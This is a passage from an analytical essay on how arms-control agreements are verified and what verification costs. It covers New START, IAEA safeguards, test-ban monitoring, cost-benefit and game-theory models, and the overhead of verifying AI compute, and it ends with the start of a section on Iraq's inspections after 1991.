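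The US government could not determine that Russia had stayed within New START's limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2022, the Arms Control Association reported. For 2023, it judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit but could not verify this, according to the Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. In its 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of that year and might at times have exceeded it slightly.

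The State Department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of deployed warheads. The missing declarations may have mattered as much as the missing inspections, since analysts no longer had a recent baseline. They had also lost the notices of missiles going into storage or submarines into long-term maintenance, which had helped them track small changes in that number.

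Countries can still do much of the verification by satellite. *New START's Uncertain Future* (Deep Cuts Commission, 2023) predicted that both sides would keep counting missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would grow less sure about warheads over time.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), Edward Ifft puts the data exchange at about 2,000 notifications a year and notes that the ban on interfering with satellites has also ended. Some experts had warned that the treaty's expiry would remove the rule against jamming satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026). The United States and Russia have also lost the commission in which their officials settled disputes about the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator,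 calls the commission "all-important" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

The inspections, data exchange, notifications and commission all depended on the same treaty and on Russia's cooperation, and Russia stopped taking part in all of them in 2022 and 2023. The satellites kept working because each country runs its own.

Russia has since promised to observe the old limits for as long as the United States does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). President Trump wants a new treaty instead, and his administration wants it to include China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations were under way by December. The three countries' leaders had met in Shenzhen on 19 November but promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

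### How much was politics?

The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited US and Russian warheads without any verification provisions, and the two sides did not agree on what counted as a warhead. US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that only recorded reductions both had already planned. According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts also expected Russia's forces to shrink after 2010 with or without New START, because its older missiles were due for retirement.

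Some of the reductions would therefore probably have happened anyway. Hafemeister gives the treaties more credit, arguing that the INF Treaty was necessary to end the Cold War peacefully. But Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors partly because he already wanted better relations with the West, so the treaty was probably both a cause and a result of better relations. The layers' clearest contribution was to give each side a detailed count of the other's forces and a way to settle small disputes before they became accusations of bad faith.

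### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Satellites are much less useful for checking nuclear material. A few kilograms of plutonium fit in a small container, and a civilian plant may have good reasons to hold far more. The IAEA therefore relies mainly on accounting. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and report how much each plant holds, receives and ships. Inspectors then count items and measure samples to check those reports.

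Inspectors establish what a plant holds on the day they visit. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements around it. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the material again. Together, these methods make it hard to remove material unnoticed from a declared store, but they don't reveal plants the state has never declared.

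Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploited that gap. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. Iraq also built large enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. Its main method used giant electromagnets, a technique that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that few people expected anyone to revive.

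Intelligence agencies could look anywhere but did little better. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list. After the war, inspectors with far greater powers found more than twenty sites involved in the weapons programme. The probability of detection had been high for the declared fuel but close to zero for the hidden plants.

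After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to turn even its declared, safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb within months. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found all of it. The war then ended the project. Had Iraq moved faster, inspectors might have discovered the loss too late for anyone to respond.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA already had the legal right to demand a special inspection outside declared sites, but had not used it to search for hidden plants and had little information about where to look. In the early 1990s, its board confirmed that right, and the agency began to use satellite photographs and other intelligence from its members.

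North Korea was the first big test of combining these methods. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors checked this claim by taking samples from the plant, and laboratory analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs then showed two places where it might have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to see both places. North Korea refused, announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

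In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that addresses several weaknesses exposed in Iraq. A state that adopts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can take environmental samples to look for traces of enrichment or plutonium work. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours if they are already at the site and want to see another building. Under these rules, inspectors already at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter its undeclared buildings on the same day.

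Under the protocol, inspectors still normally need a specific question or inconsistency to resolve before they can visit a place that the state has not declared. Joining the protocol is voluntary, though more than 140 states have brought it into force. South Korea did so in 2004 and then disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. This small success suggests that a wider duty to declare can reveal activities that ordinary accounting misses.

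Several larger secrets came to light by other means. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States. Israel bombed a reactor under construction in Syria in 2007, before the IAEA knew it existed. None of the three countries had the protocol in force at the time, so these cases are weak evidence of how well it works. But they suggest that a state with something to hide is less likely to adopt it, which makes the protocol's record look better than it would if every state had joined.

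South Africa shows how much easier verification is when a government wants others to believe it. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors could examine its production records, question its staff and visit the sites, and they found its account of its nuclear material consistent. Most other states under safeguards have probably never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that inspections deter states from building one.

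### Three inspections or seven

A nuclear test is a single explosion that instruments in other countries can often detect. In the early 1960s, however, seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union.

By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work.

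A rough calculation suggests that the quality of the seismometers mattered more than whether there were three or seven inspections a year. Suppose that 100 ambiguous tremors occur in a year, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspecting the right place always reveals it. If inspectors choose places at random, three inspections have a 3% chance of finding the test and seven have a 7% chance. If better seismometers reduce the ambiguous tremors to ten, including the test, the chances rise to 30% and 70%.

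The two sides did not agree on a complete ban. The treaty that they and Britain signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor without entering the others' territory. It left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors, and the signatories moved their testing underground. Treaties of 1974 and 1976 limited only the size of underground explosions.

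### Four kinds of sensor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Daley notes that an international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor such a ban. Much of the technical work was therefore done before governments were ready to negotiate. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories worldwide. Most of the stations already work and send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares the data with member states.

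| Sensor | Planned stations | What it detects | What it may miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground | Small explosions can look like earthquakes or mine blasts |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans | Tests far from the sea |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air | Deep underground tests |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases | A well-sealed test may leak nothing, and wind can take weeks to bring what does leak |

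The first three kinds of sensor can show when and where an explosion happened, but only radioactive material can prove that it was nuclear. Computer models of the wind help trace the material back to the explosion.

If the evidence remains unclear, the treaty allows a member to request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 states on the Executive Council would have to approve. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days. They would listen for aftershocks and look for disturbed ground and radioactive gases such as argon-37. Half of the argon-37 decays every 35 days, so a long delay could destroy the evidence.

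No state can request such an inspection yet, because the treaty is not in force. It can enter into force only once 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, the sensors operate provisionally.

### What the sensors have caught

Seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was smaller than one kiloton, the explosion size the network was designed to detect. Radionuclide stations found xenon gas that analysts could confidently link to a test only after the 2006 and 2013 tests, and in 2013 the gas took 55 days to appear. But North Korea announced every test, so none of these was an explosion that a government was trying to hide.

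In May 1998, while the network was still under construction, seismometers easily detected India's first round of tests. Two days later India announced two more, both well below a kiloton, which no known station outside India had recorded. A state might also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity. Daley recounts that opponents of a complete ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging the cavity and hiding the other signs. Both sides based their standards for adequate verification on more than the science.

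The sensors have also helped to clear up a false alarm. In August 1997, US officials suspected that Russia had tested a weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists located the tremor under the sea, more than 100 kilometres away, and most concluded that it was an earthquake. An accusation made in 2019 has been harder to settle. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably carrying out very small tests, which Russia denied. Explosions of that size can be too weak for distant sensors to detect, and inspectors cannot visit the site without a treaty in force.

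Politics probably explains more of the restraint than the sensors do. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996, before most of the stations existed. The network makes it easier for each country to trust that the others have stopped, at least for larger explosions. It has done much less to reduce opposition to the treaty. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification, and has not voted on it again, although the network has since grown to around 300 working stations.

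## When the cost of verification exceeds its benefit

Governments must pay for sensors, inspectors and data exchanges. For the test-ban network alone, *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass 1996) cites early estimates of $100 million to set it up and $60 million to $80 million a year to run it. Each extra layer of verification adds less benefit than the one before but is usually no cheaper, so at some point the next layer costs more than it is worth.

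### When another layer stops paying

Suppose that detecting every violation by state A would be worth 100 to state B. B can buy independent verification layers at a cost of 10 each, and each detects half of all violations. The first layer adds 50, the second 25 and the third 12.5, but the fourth adds only 6.25, which is less than it costs. B therefore does best with three layers, which leave it 57.5 ahead. Ten layers would detect 99.9% of violations but cost 100, leaving B slightly worse off than with no verification.

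In general, if certain detection is worth V, and each layer costs k and detects a share p of violations, the nth layer pays for itself when

Vp(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ > k

In this example each layer adds half as much as the one before, so doubling V justifies only one more layer. If V rose tenfold, to 1,000, B should buy only six layers instead of three. Weaknesses shared between layers reduce the number worth buying. If a fifth of each layer's misses had a cause common to all the layers, the third would add only 9.6 under the beta-factor model, and B should stop at two.

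V also depends on how likely A is to cheat. If an undetected violation would cost B 1,000 and the chance that A will attempt a violation is one in ten, certain detection is worth 100. If relations improve and the chance falls to one in fifty, certain detection is worth 20, and even the first layer only covers its cost.

So far A's behaviour has not depended on B's layers. But A may stop cheating once detection is likely enough that cheating is no longer worthwhile, and further layers then add no deterrence. The table shows B's net value if preventing a violation is worth as much to B as catching one.

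| Layers | Detection probability | Net value if A is never deterred | Net value if A stops cheating at 0.67 | Net value if A stops cheating at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 55 | 80 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 57.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 53.75 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 46.9 | 50 | 50 |

With a threshold of 0.67, two layers deter A and a third is wasted. At 0.9, a fourth layer is worth adding because it stops A from cheating. At 0.95, B would need five layers to deter A, and would do better to use three and accept that A might cheat.

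B can only guess where A's threshold lies, but adding layers as a precaution is not always sensible. If thresholds of 0.67 and 0.9 are equally likely, two layers are worth 67.5 on average, three 63.75 and four 60.

### Costs and savings in 1990

In 1990 the United States was close to adopting five accords that relied on on-site inspections. They were START, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe (CFE), the two nuclear test treaties of 1974 and 1976, and an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most existing ones. The Congressional Budget Office estimated what compliance and inspections would cost the United States, in millions of 1990 dollars.

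| Accord | One-time cost | Annual cost | Eventual annual savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 410–1,830 | 100–390 | At least 9,000, together with CFE |
| CFE | 105–780 | 25–100 | Included in the figure for START |
| Two nuclear test treaties | 85–200 | 50–100 | None expected |
| Chemical weapons agreement | 45–220 | 15–70 | About 200 |

The total came to between $0.6 billion and $3.0 billion in one-time costs, plus between $0.2 billion and $0.7 billion a year. Most of the one-time cost of START was for destroying American weapons, not for checking Soviet ones. Costs could exceed savings in the first year or two, because the government would have to destroy equipment and prepare its bases before it had saved much on smaller forces. After that, even at the highest cost estimates, one full year of savings would cover the one-time costs and eight years of inspections.

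The savings are harder to attribute to a treaty than the costs are. The Soviet threat was already receding, so the United States might have cut its forces without one. The budget office acknowledged this, but thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to destroy its heaviest missiles or thousands of tanks unless a treaty required it. Without that assurance, the United States might not have made large cuts.

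The estimates also left out satellites, which cost up to $1.75 billion each. The United States already collected most of the necessary pictures for military purposes, so the treaties added little to its satellite costs. Verification would add much more to the costs of a state without its own satellites.

Inspections under the INF Treaty cost less than expected. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the permanent watch at Votkinsk and Magna would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. Krass cites a later government estimate of $12.4 million, and an average of about $60,000 for each short visit to a base. Even so, the permanent watch cost about ten times as much as a year of short visits, and Krass doubted that it was worth the extra money. The low figures leave out some costs, such as the salaries of military inspectors and the work of counterintelligence officers.

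Hosting an inspection usually costs more than conducting one, because the host has to prepare the site and protect its secrets. Under START, the Congressional Budget Office expected the United States to spend $5 million to $50 million a year hosting short-notice inspections and $2 million to $5 million a year conducting them in the Soviet Union.

### Verifying limits that both sides already kept

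The 1974 and 1976 treaties limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union appear to have kept to that limit for about 15 years, although neither treaty was in force. US officials monitored Soviet tests with distant seismometers.

Washington then applied a stricter standard. In the 1970s officials had asked for "adequate" verification, which would reliably detect violations large enough to matter militarily. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would detect any violation with very high probability or certainty. Such a change can be expensive. If each layer detects half of all violations, B needs four layers to reach a detection probability of 0.9 and seven to reach 0.99.

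The administration insisted on using a method called CORRTEX to verify the test treaties. Technicians drill a second hole beside the one that holds the nuclear device and run a cable down it. The explosion crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the size of the blast. CORRTEX had an error of about 30%, compared with 50% for distant seismometers. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, Krass calculates that nine times out of ten CORRTEX would give a reading between 115 and 195 kilotons, while seismometers would give one between 100 and 225.

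This improvement did little to prevent cheating, and Krass called the arrangement "verification overkill". Soviet planners could not know in advance how an oversized test would register on American seismometers, so the wider margin of error was a risk for them too. CORRTEX also required a team at the test site for about ten weeks before each explosion. The budget office estimated an annual cost of $50 million to $100 million for two to six monitored tests, which is roughly $17 million to $25 million per test.

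Negotiators made verification even more expensive when they disagreed over which of two measuring techniques to use and settled the dispute by adopting both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside*. The final treaties provided for soil and rock samples, cable measurements and seismic stations inside each country. The US On-Site Inspection Agency estimated that all this would cost $100 million more over three years than monitoring from a distance. A Pentagon official told the newspaper that the United States had managed without these rights before, but now had to use every one it had won or look unserious about verification.

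The best defence of the extra layers is political. Robert Einhorn of the State Department observed that an agreement needing legislative approval has to meet a higher standard than national security alone would require. A technically redundant layer can be worth adding if a valuable treaty would fail without it. In this case, though, the treaties mostly formalized limits that both countries already observed, so little would have been lost if they had failed. Both countries soon stopped testing, but the inspection agency still spent about $4 million a year to stay ready to resume inspections.

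### Is money ever the obstacle?

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the budget for monitoring is "typically negligible" compared with the cost of arming or war. They put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2016. Monitoring could in theory be expensive enough to make an agreement pointless, but they suspect that this is rare. They see the exposure of military secrets as a much greater obstacle.

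The American figures mostly support them. At the highest 1990 estimates, the five accords would cost $0.7 billion a year to maintain and save more than $9 billion. Krass put the annual cost of all US arms control in the mid-1990s at about $1 billion, including aid to former Soviet republics for dismantling weapons. That was less than 0.5% of a $260 billion military budget. The total left out satellites and the destruction of old chemical weapons. Adding Krass's rough allowance of $1 billion for satellites and other intelligence systems would still keep it below 1% of the budget.

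Coe and Vaynman ask whether an agreement as a whole is worth having, but the break-even calculation is used to decide whether to add one more layer. A treaty can be worth having and still contain a wasteful layer. The permanent watch under the INF Treaty may have been one.

Their view is most convincing when the parties limit large and expensive weapons, because cuts save a lot of money and inspectors have few sites to visit. It is less convincing when the agreement saves nothing, as with the test treaties, or when the banned activity is cheap and resembles ordinary industry. The Congressional Budget Office noted that tens of thousands of chemical plants worldwide could produce chemical weapons. A list of sites that could produce biological weapons would include breweries and yogurt plants. Krass expected that giving all such sites even a small chance of being inspected would cost more than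 verifying the chemical weapons ban and still reassure few people.

### Models that put a price on commitment

Evolutionary game theorists have studied when a commitment is worth arranging. In their models, players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) applies this method to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner a benefit of b. Before the game, a "proposer" can offer its partner a deal to cooperate, and pays ε to set it up. A partner who accepts and then cheats must pay the proposer δ. If the partner refuses, the two do not play and both get nothing.

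Proposers have to compete with free-riders, who cooperate when somebody else arranges a deal but never pay for one themselves. Two proposers who meet each earn b − c − ε/2 on average, since each pays for half of their deals. A proposer who meets a free-rider earns b − c − ε, and the free-rider earns b − c. Two free-riders cheat each other and earn nothing. If half the population are proposers and half are free-riders, proposers earn more when

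ε < 2(b − c)/3

Proposers also have to compete with fake committers, who accept the deal and then cheat. The same comparison gives a second condition:

δ > c + 3ε/4

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between A and B, b = 2 and c = 1, so a deal must cost less than 0.67 to arrange. If it costs 0.4, the payment for breaking it must exceed 1.3.

Sharing the setup cost, ε, makes commitment much easier. If proposers deal only with those who will pay half, ε can be as high as 2(b − c), and the payment for breaking a deal, δ, only has to exceed c + ε/4. In the example, ε could be as high as 2, and with ε at 0.4, δ would only have to exceed 1.1.

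If the injured party collects the payment with probability p, then pδ replaces δ in the second condition. Verification raises p, but it also adds to ε. Suppose δ is 1.5 and B pays the whole setup cost, which covers only independent verification layers that each cost 0.1 and detect half of all violations. With two layers, pδ is 1.125, just short of the 1.15 required. Three to six layers satisfy both conditions. Seven layers cost 0.7, so free-riders do better than proposers. If δ is only 1.3, no number of layers satisfies both conditions.

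*Words are not Wind* (2023) describes a similar limit in a model with reputations. Cooperation was high in almost every case where the benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the commitment. But when players often misjudged what others had done, cooperation declined if the benefit was far above that limit.

A commitment can also make the parties worse off if they would have done well without it. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that choose between a more and a less profitable technology, and lose part of the benefit if both choose the same one. Suppose the better technology brings in 6, the other brings in 2, and each costs 1. If the firms agree to choose different technologies, share the proceeds equally and pay 1 between them to arrange the deal, each earns 2.5.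 If they both choose the better technology and competition leaves them 30% of its benefit, each earns only 0.8, so the deal is worth making. If competition is mild and leaves them 80%, each earns 3.8 without a deal, which is more than the 2.5 they would earn with one.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose between safe work and faster, riskier work. If risky work is one and a half times as fast, developers are collectively better off taking the risk when the chance of disaster is below about 33%, so punishing all risky work can reduce their total payoff. Between 33% and 78%, they would all gain from working safely, but competition pushes them towards risk. Han and colleagues found it better to punish only developers who had promised to work safely and broken that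 promise.

That result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster destroys the risk-taking developer's own benefits but harms nobody outside the race. If a disaster also harmed the public, a 33% chance of one would hardly justify leniency.

All these models describe populations in which unsuccessful strategies die out as players imitate more successful ones. A treaty between two governments does not work that way, so the exact limits on ε and δ matter less than how they vary together.

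### The cost of checking AI workloads

Many ways of checking what AI chips have done require more computation as the chips do more work. Researchers therefore usually state this overhead as a share of the original computation. The most direct check is to repeat the computation and compare the results.

*SciCheck* (2026) reports verification times for very small models, with about 300,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Full verification took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, partly because the verifier first had to complete a separate training run for comparison. Repeating ten sampled segments of training took 0.38 seconds for one type of model, compared with 24.8 seconds for retraining, and 0.88 seconds for another, compared with 7 seconds. But a verifier cannot tell from the samples alone how large a difference is suspicious.

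Sampling also takes more work than re-running the sampled steps alone. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, divides the work into starting up, restoring a saved copy of the model, re-running the steps that follow it and checking the result. If a developer saves a copy every 100 steps, checking one random step means re-running about 50 steps on average. Saving copies more often reduces this work but requires more storage.

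Verifiers can reduce verification costs and the amount of data they store and transmit by accepting an approximate match. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method in which a committee replays selected intervals of training and compares statistical summaries of how the model was changing. It reports that exact replay costs 4.75 times as much to verify as this method and needs about 1,149 times as much storage and data transmission.

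A verifier also needs a much larger sample to detect smaller violations. Suppose it divides a training run into 1,000 segments and wants a 90% chance of selecting at least one that breaks the rules. The IAEA's sampling formula requires it to re-run 45 segments if 50 break the rules, 369 if five do, and 900 if only one does. Checking for a single forbidden segment therefore takes nearly as much computation as repeating the whole run.

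Verifying an honest developer's declaration can also take extra work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier would have to account for the difference before ruling out a second, hidden job.

Another approach is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data while processing it and issues a signed record of the software it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with and without this protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Running a trained model was 1% to 3% slower with a good configuration and 30% to 40% slower with a bad one. Training on all eight chips was 10% to 13% slower because the traffic between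 chips had to be encrypted; the calculations themselves took no longer. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study of older chips in which data transfer was also an important source of delay.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures. They also did not test whether the protection can withstand an attack or measure traffic between machines, which matters for training runs that use thousands of chips.

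Cryptographic proofs offer the strongest guarantee but require by far the most computation. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a model produced a given output without revealing the model. *ZKTorch* (2025) presents a system that can produce such proofs for a wide range of models on a single server. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this system needs about 2,646 seconds to prove each token, or fragment of a word, from a 7-billion-parameter model. Its figures for another proof system, zkLLM, imply that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days.

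More recent figures are lower but still large. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *NanoZK* (2026) reports about six seconds for a single block of a very small model, and a full model contains many blocks. Checking a finished proof takes seconds or less, so the party under inspection does nearly all the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a method that takes milliseconds but relies on assumptions about how models behave instead of on established cryptography.

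If a training run costs $500 million, full verification would cost $750 million to $1.15 billion, based on the range in *SciCheck* across all model sizes (1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining). Confidential computing would use $50 million to $65 million of chip time, and re-running 45 of 1,000 segments would cost about $23 million. These figures extrapolate from much smaller systems and could be far off. They suggest that Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms control may hold for AI if verifiers check samples, but not if they repeat or prove everything.

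### Scarce inspectors and lost time

Inspection time can be scarcer than money. Krass reports that the IAEA's safeguards budget, adjusted for inflation, had barely changed since 1984, while the number of sites kept growing. Inspectors spent about 11,000 days in the field in 1990 but 9,500 in 1994. The share of sites where the agency fully met its inspection goals fell from 83% to 68%.

Most of the IAEA's safeguards effort went to countries that few people suspected. Germany and Japan accounted for 60% of the safeguards budget because they had so much nuclear material. Krass thought that most people would happily give up ten years of routine checks in Canada for one day at North Korea's two suspected waste sites. The IAEA could not openly make such a trade, since its members expect equal treatment. If the number of inspectors is fixed, each visit means giving up the most useful visit they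 could have made instead.

Negotiating another layer also takes time. The 1974 test treaty took effect more than 16 years after its signature, once negotiators had added CORRTEX. The delay did little harm, because both countries observed the limit anyway. It would have done much more harm if they had been racing to build something the treaty banned.

Suppose the regime's costs and benefits in the break-even example accrue evenly over ten years. B can start now with three layers, for a net value of 57.5, or spend the first year negotiating a fourth. Even if the fourth layer cost nothing, waiting would give B (93.75 − 30) × 0.9, or about 57.4, so the year's delay would cancel the layer's whole benefit.

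Delay is a particular concern for AI agreements because much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips, and that some checks need special computing clusters that both sides trust. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, although it is unclear how well they would work. States could therefore start with these weaker measures and add the technical ones later, provided that the first version of the agreement allows for them.

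## When inspections reveal too much

Inspectors who search a factory for banned missiles may also learn what else it makes, who guards it and where an attack would do the most damage. Coe and Vaynman see this exposure as the main reason arms control is rare. They call the problem the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also help a rival win a war or an arms race.

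### A lower and an upper limit on openness

Coe and Vaynman model the problem as a game of many rounds, in which state A might arm and state B might monitor it. Each round has four steps.

1. B either offers A a peaceful settlement of their disputes or takes a costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. A costly action ends the game.
2. A decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
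3. If A accepts, it decides in secret whether to work on a new weapon. The work costs k and succeeds in that round with probability λ. A success shifts the balance of power, and B learns of it at once.
4. If the work fails, B still discovers the attempt with probability τ. This is lower while B relies on its own satellites and spies, and higher once A admits inspectors.

Openness also improves B's prospects in a conflict and worsens A's, because inspectors may pick out targets, recruit informants or help plotters.

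For a deal to last, A must prefer compliance to secret work. Let R be the most that B can offer A for complying, and W how much better off A would be with the weapon than under punishment. A forfeits R if the work succeeds, or if it fails and B detects it. Leaving aside a small discount on future payoffs, A complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λW − k

Suppose that λ is 0.1, W is 50, k is 1 and R is 10. B then needs a τ of at least 0.33, which is the lower limit on openness. If A could build the weapon faster, so that λ was 0.2, the limit would rise to 0.875.

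The upper limit on what inspections can reveal depends on how much B would gain by using the findings to attack A. Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two states together, and A could secure 34 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The deal must then give A at least 34, leaving at most 66 for B. If the inspectors' findings raise B's payoff from attacking above 66, no division of the benefits will satisfy both states.

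A deal with inspections is possible only if the least openness that makes A comply does not exceed the most that B can be given without exploiting it. Suppose A complies only when openness, τ, is at least 0.6. No level of inspection works if B would exploit any openness beyond 0.5, but if B could be trusted up to 0.8, any level from 0.6 to 0.8 would work.

Without the trade-off, there is no upper limit on monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of monitoring always supports a deal, however strongly A is tempted to cheat. If monitoring were perfect, B would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Both states would therefore lose nothing by trying the deal, and would save the cost of arming. Monitoring does not have to be perfect, because A is better off with the deal than without it. An extension in their appendix gives the same result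 when both states can arm, but a severe trade-off for either state is then enough to prevent a deal.

The model also suggests that a state with no violation to hide may refuse inspectors because it wants to keep its advantages in a possible war.

### Which weapons are hardest to inspect safely

The trade-off is more severe when the weapon being limited shares a site with other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Producing the material is slow and happens at a few large plants. Turning it into weapons is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit all of them.

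In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 weapon technologies by how easily observers can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
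|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: many ways to verify a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with little or limited access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe made these classifications themselves from case studies, so knowing which negotiations failed may have influenced some of their judgments. But the pattern fits the model, since states have accepted intrusive inspections mainly where inspectors would see little else of value.

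### Each layer adds exposure

Suppose A complies only if the detection probability, D, is at least 0.67, and B keeps to the deal only if exploiting what it learns would gain it less than 10. Each layer independently detects 40% of violations. B's satellites would watch A anyway, so they expose nothing new, but every other layer requires A's consent. The table shows B's gain from exploitation in two cases. In the first, the values of the secrets revealed by each layer add up. In the second, each pair of layers that require consent also reveals something worth another 3.

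| Layers | D | Gain if each consensual layer reveals 4 | Gain if each pair also reveals 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus data exchange | 0.64 | 4 | 4 |
| Plus inspections | 0.78 | 8 | 11 |
| Plus staff interviews | 0.87 | 12 | 21 |

If the layers reveal only their own separate secrets, three layers satisfy both states. If they also reveal secrets in combination, two layers detect too little and three expose too much. For example, a repair schedule and a guard roster may each be harmless, but together they might show when a base is weakest. The two states therefore need to assess the layers together, since approving each one separately would miss this effect.

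*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argues that AI makes such assessments harder. A state used to have a fair idea of what it had to hide, but now it cannot easily predict what a rival's AI will infer from many harmless details. Commercial satellites have the opposite effect on some secrets, because an inspection no longer gives away a base's location once anyone can buy a picture of it.

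### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, checked the declarations. The Council tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament and, as the Arms Control Association explains, left open the use of force.

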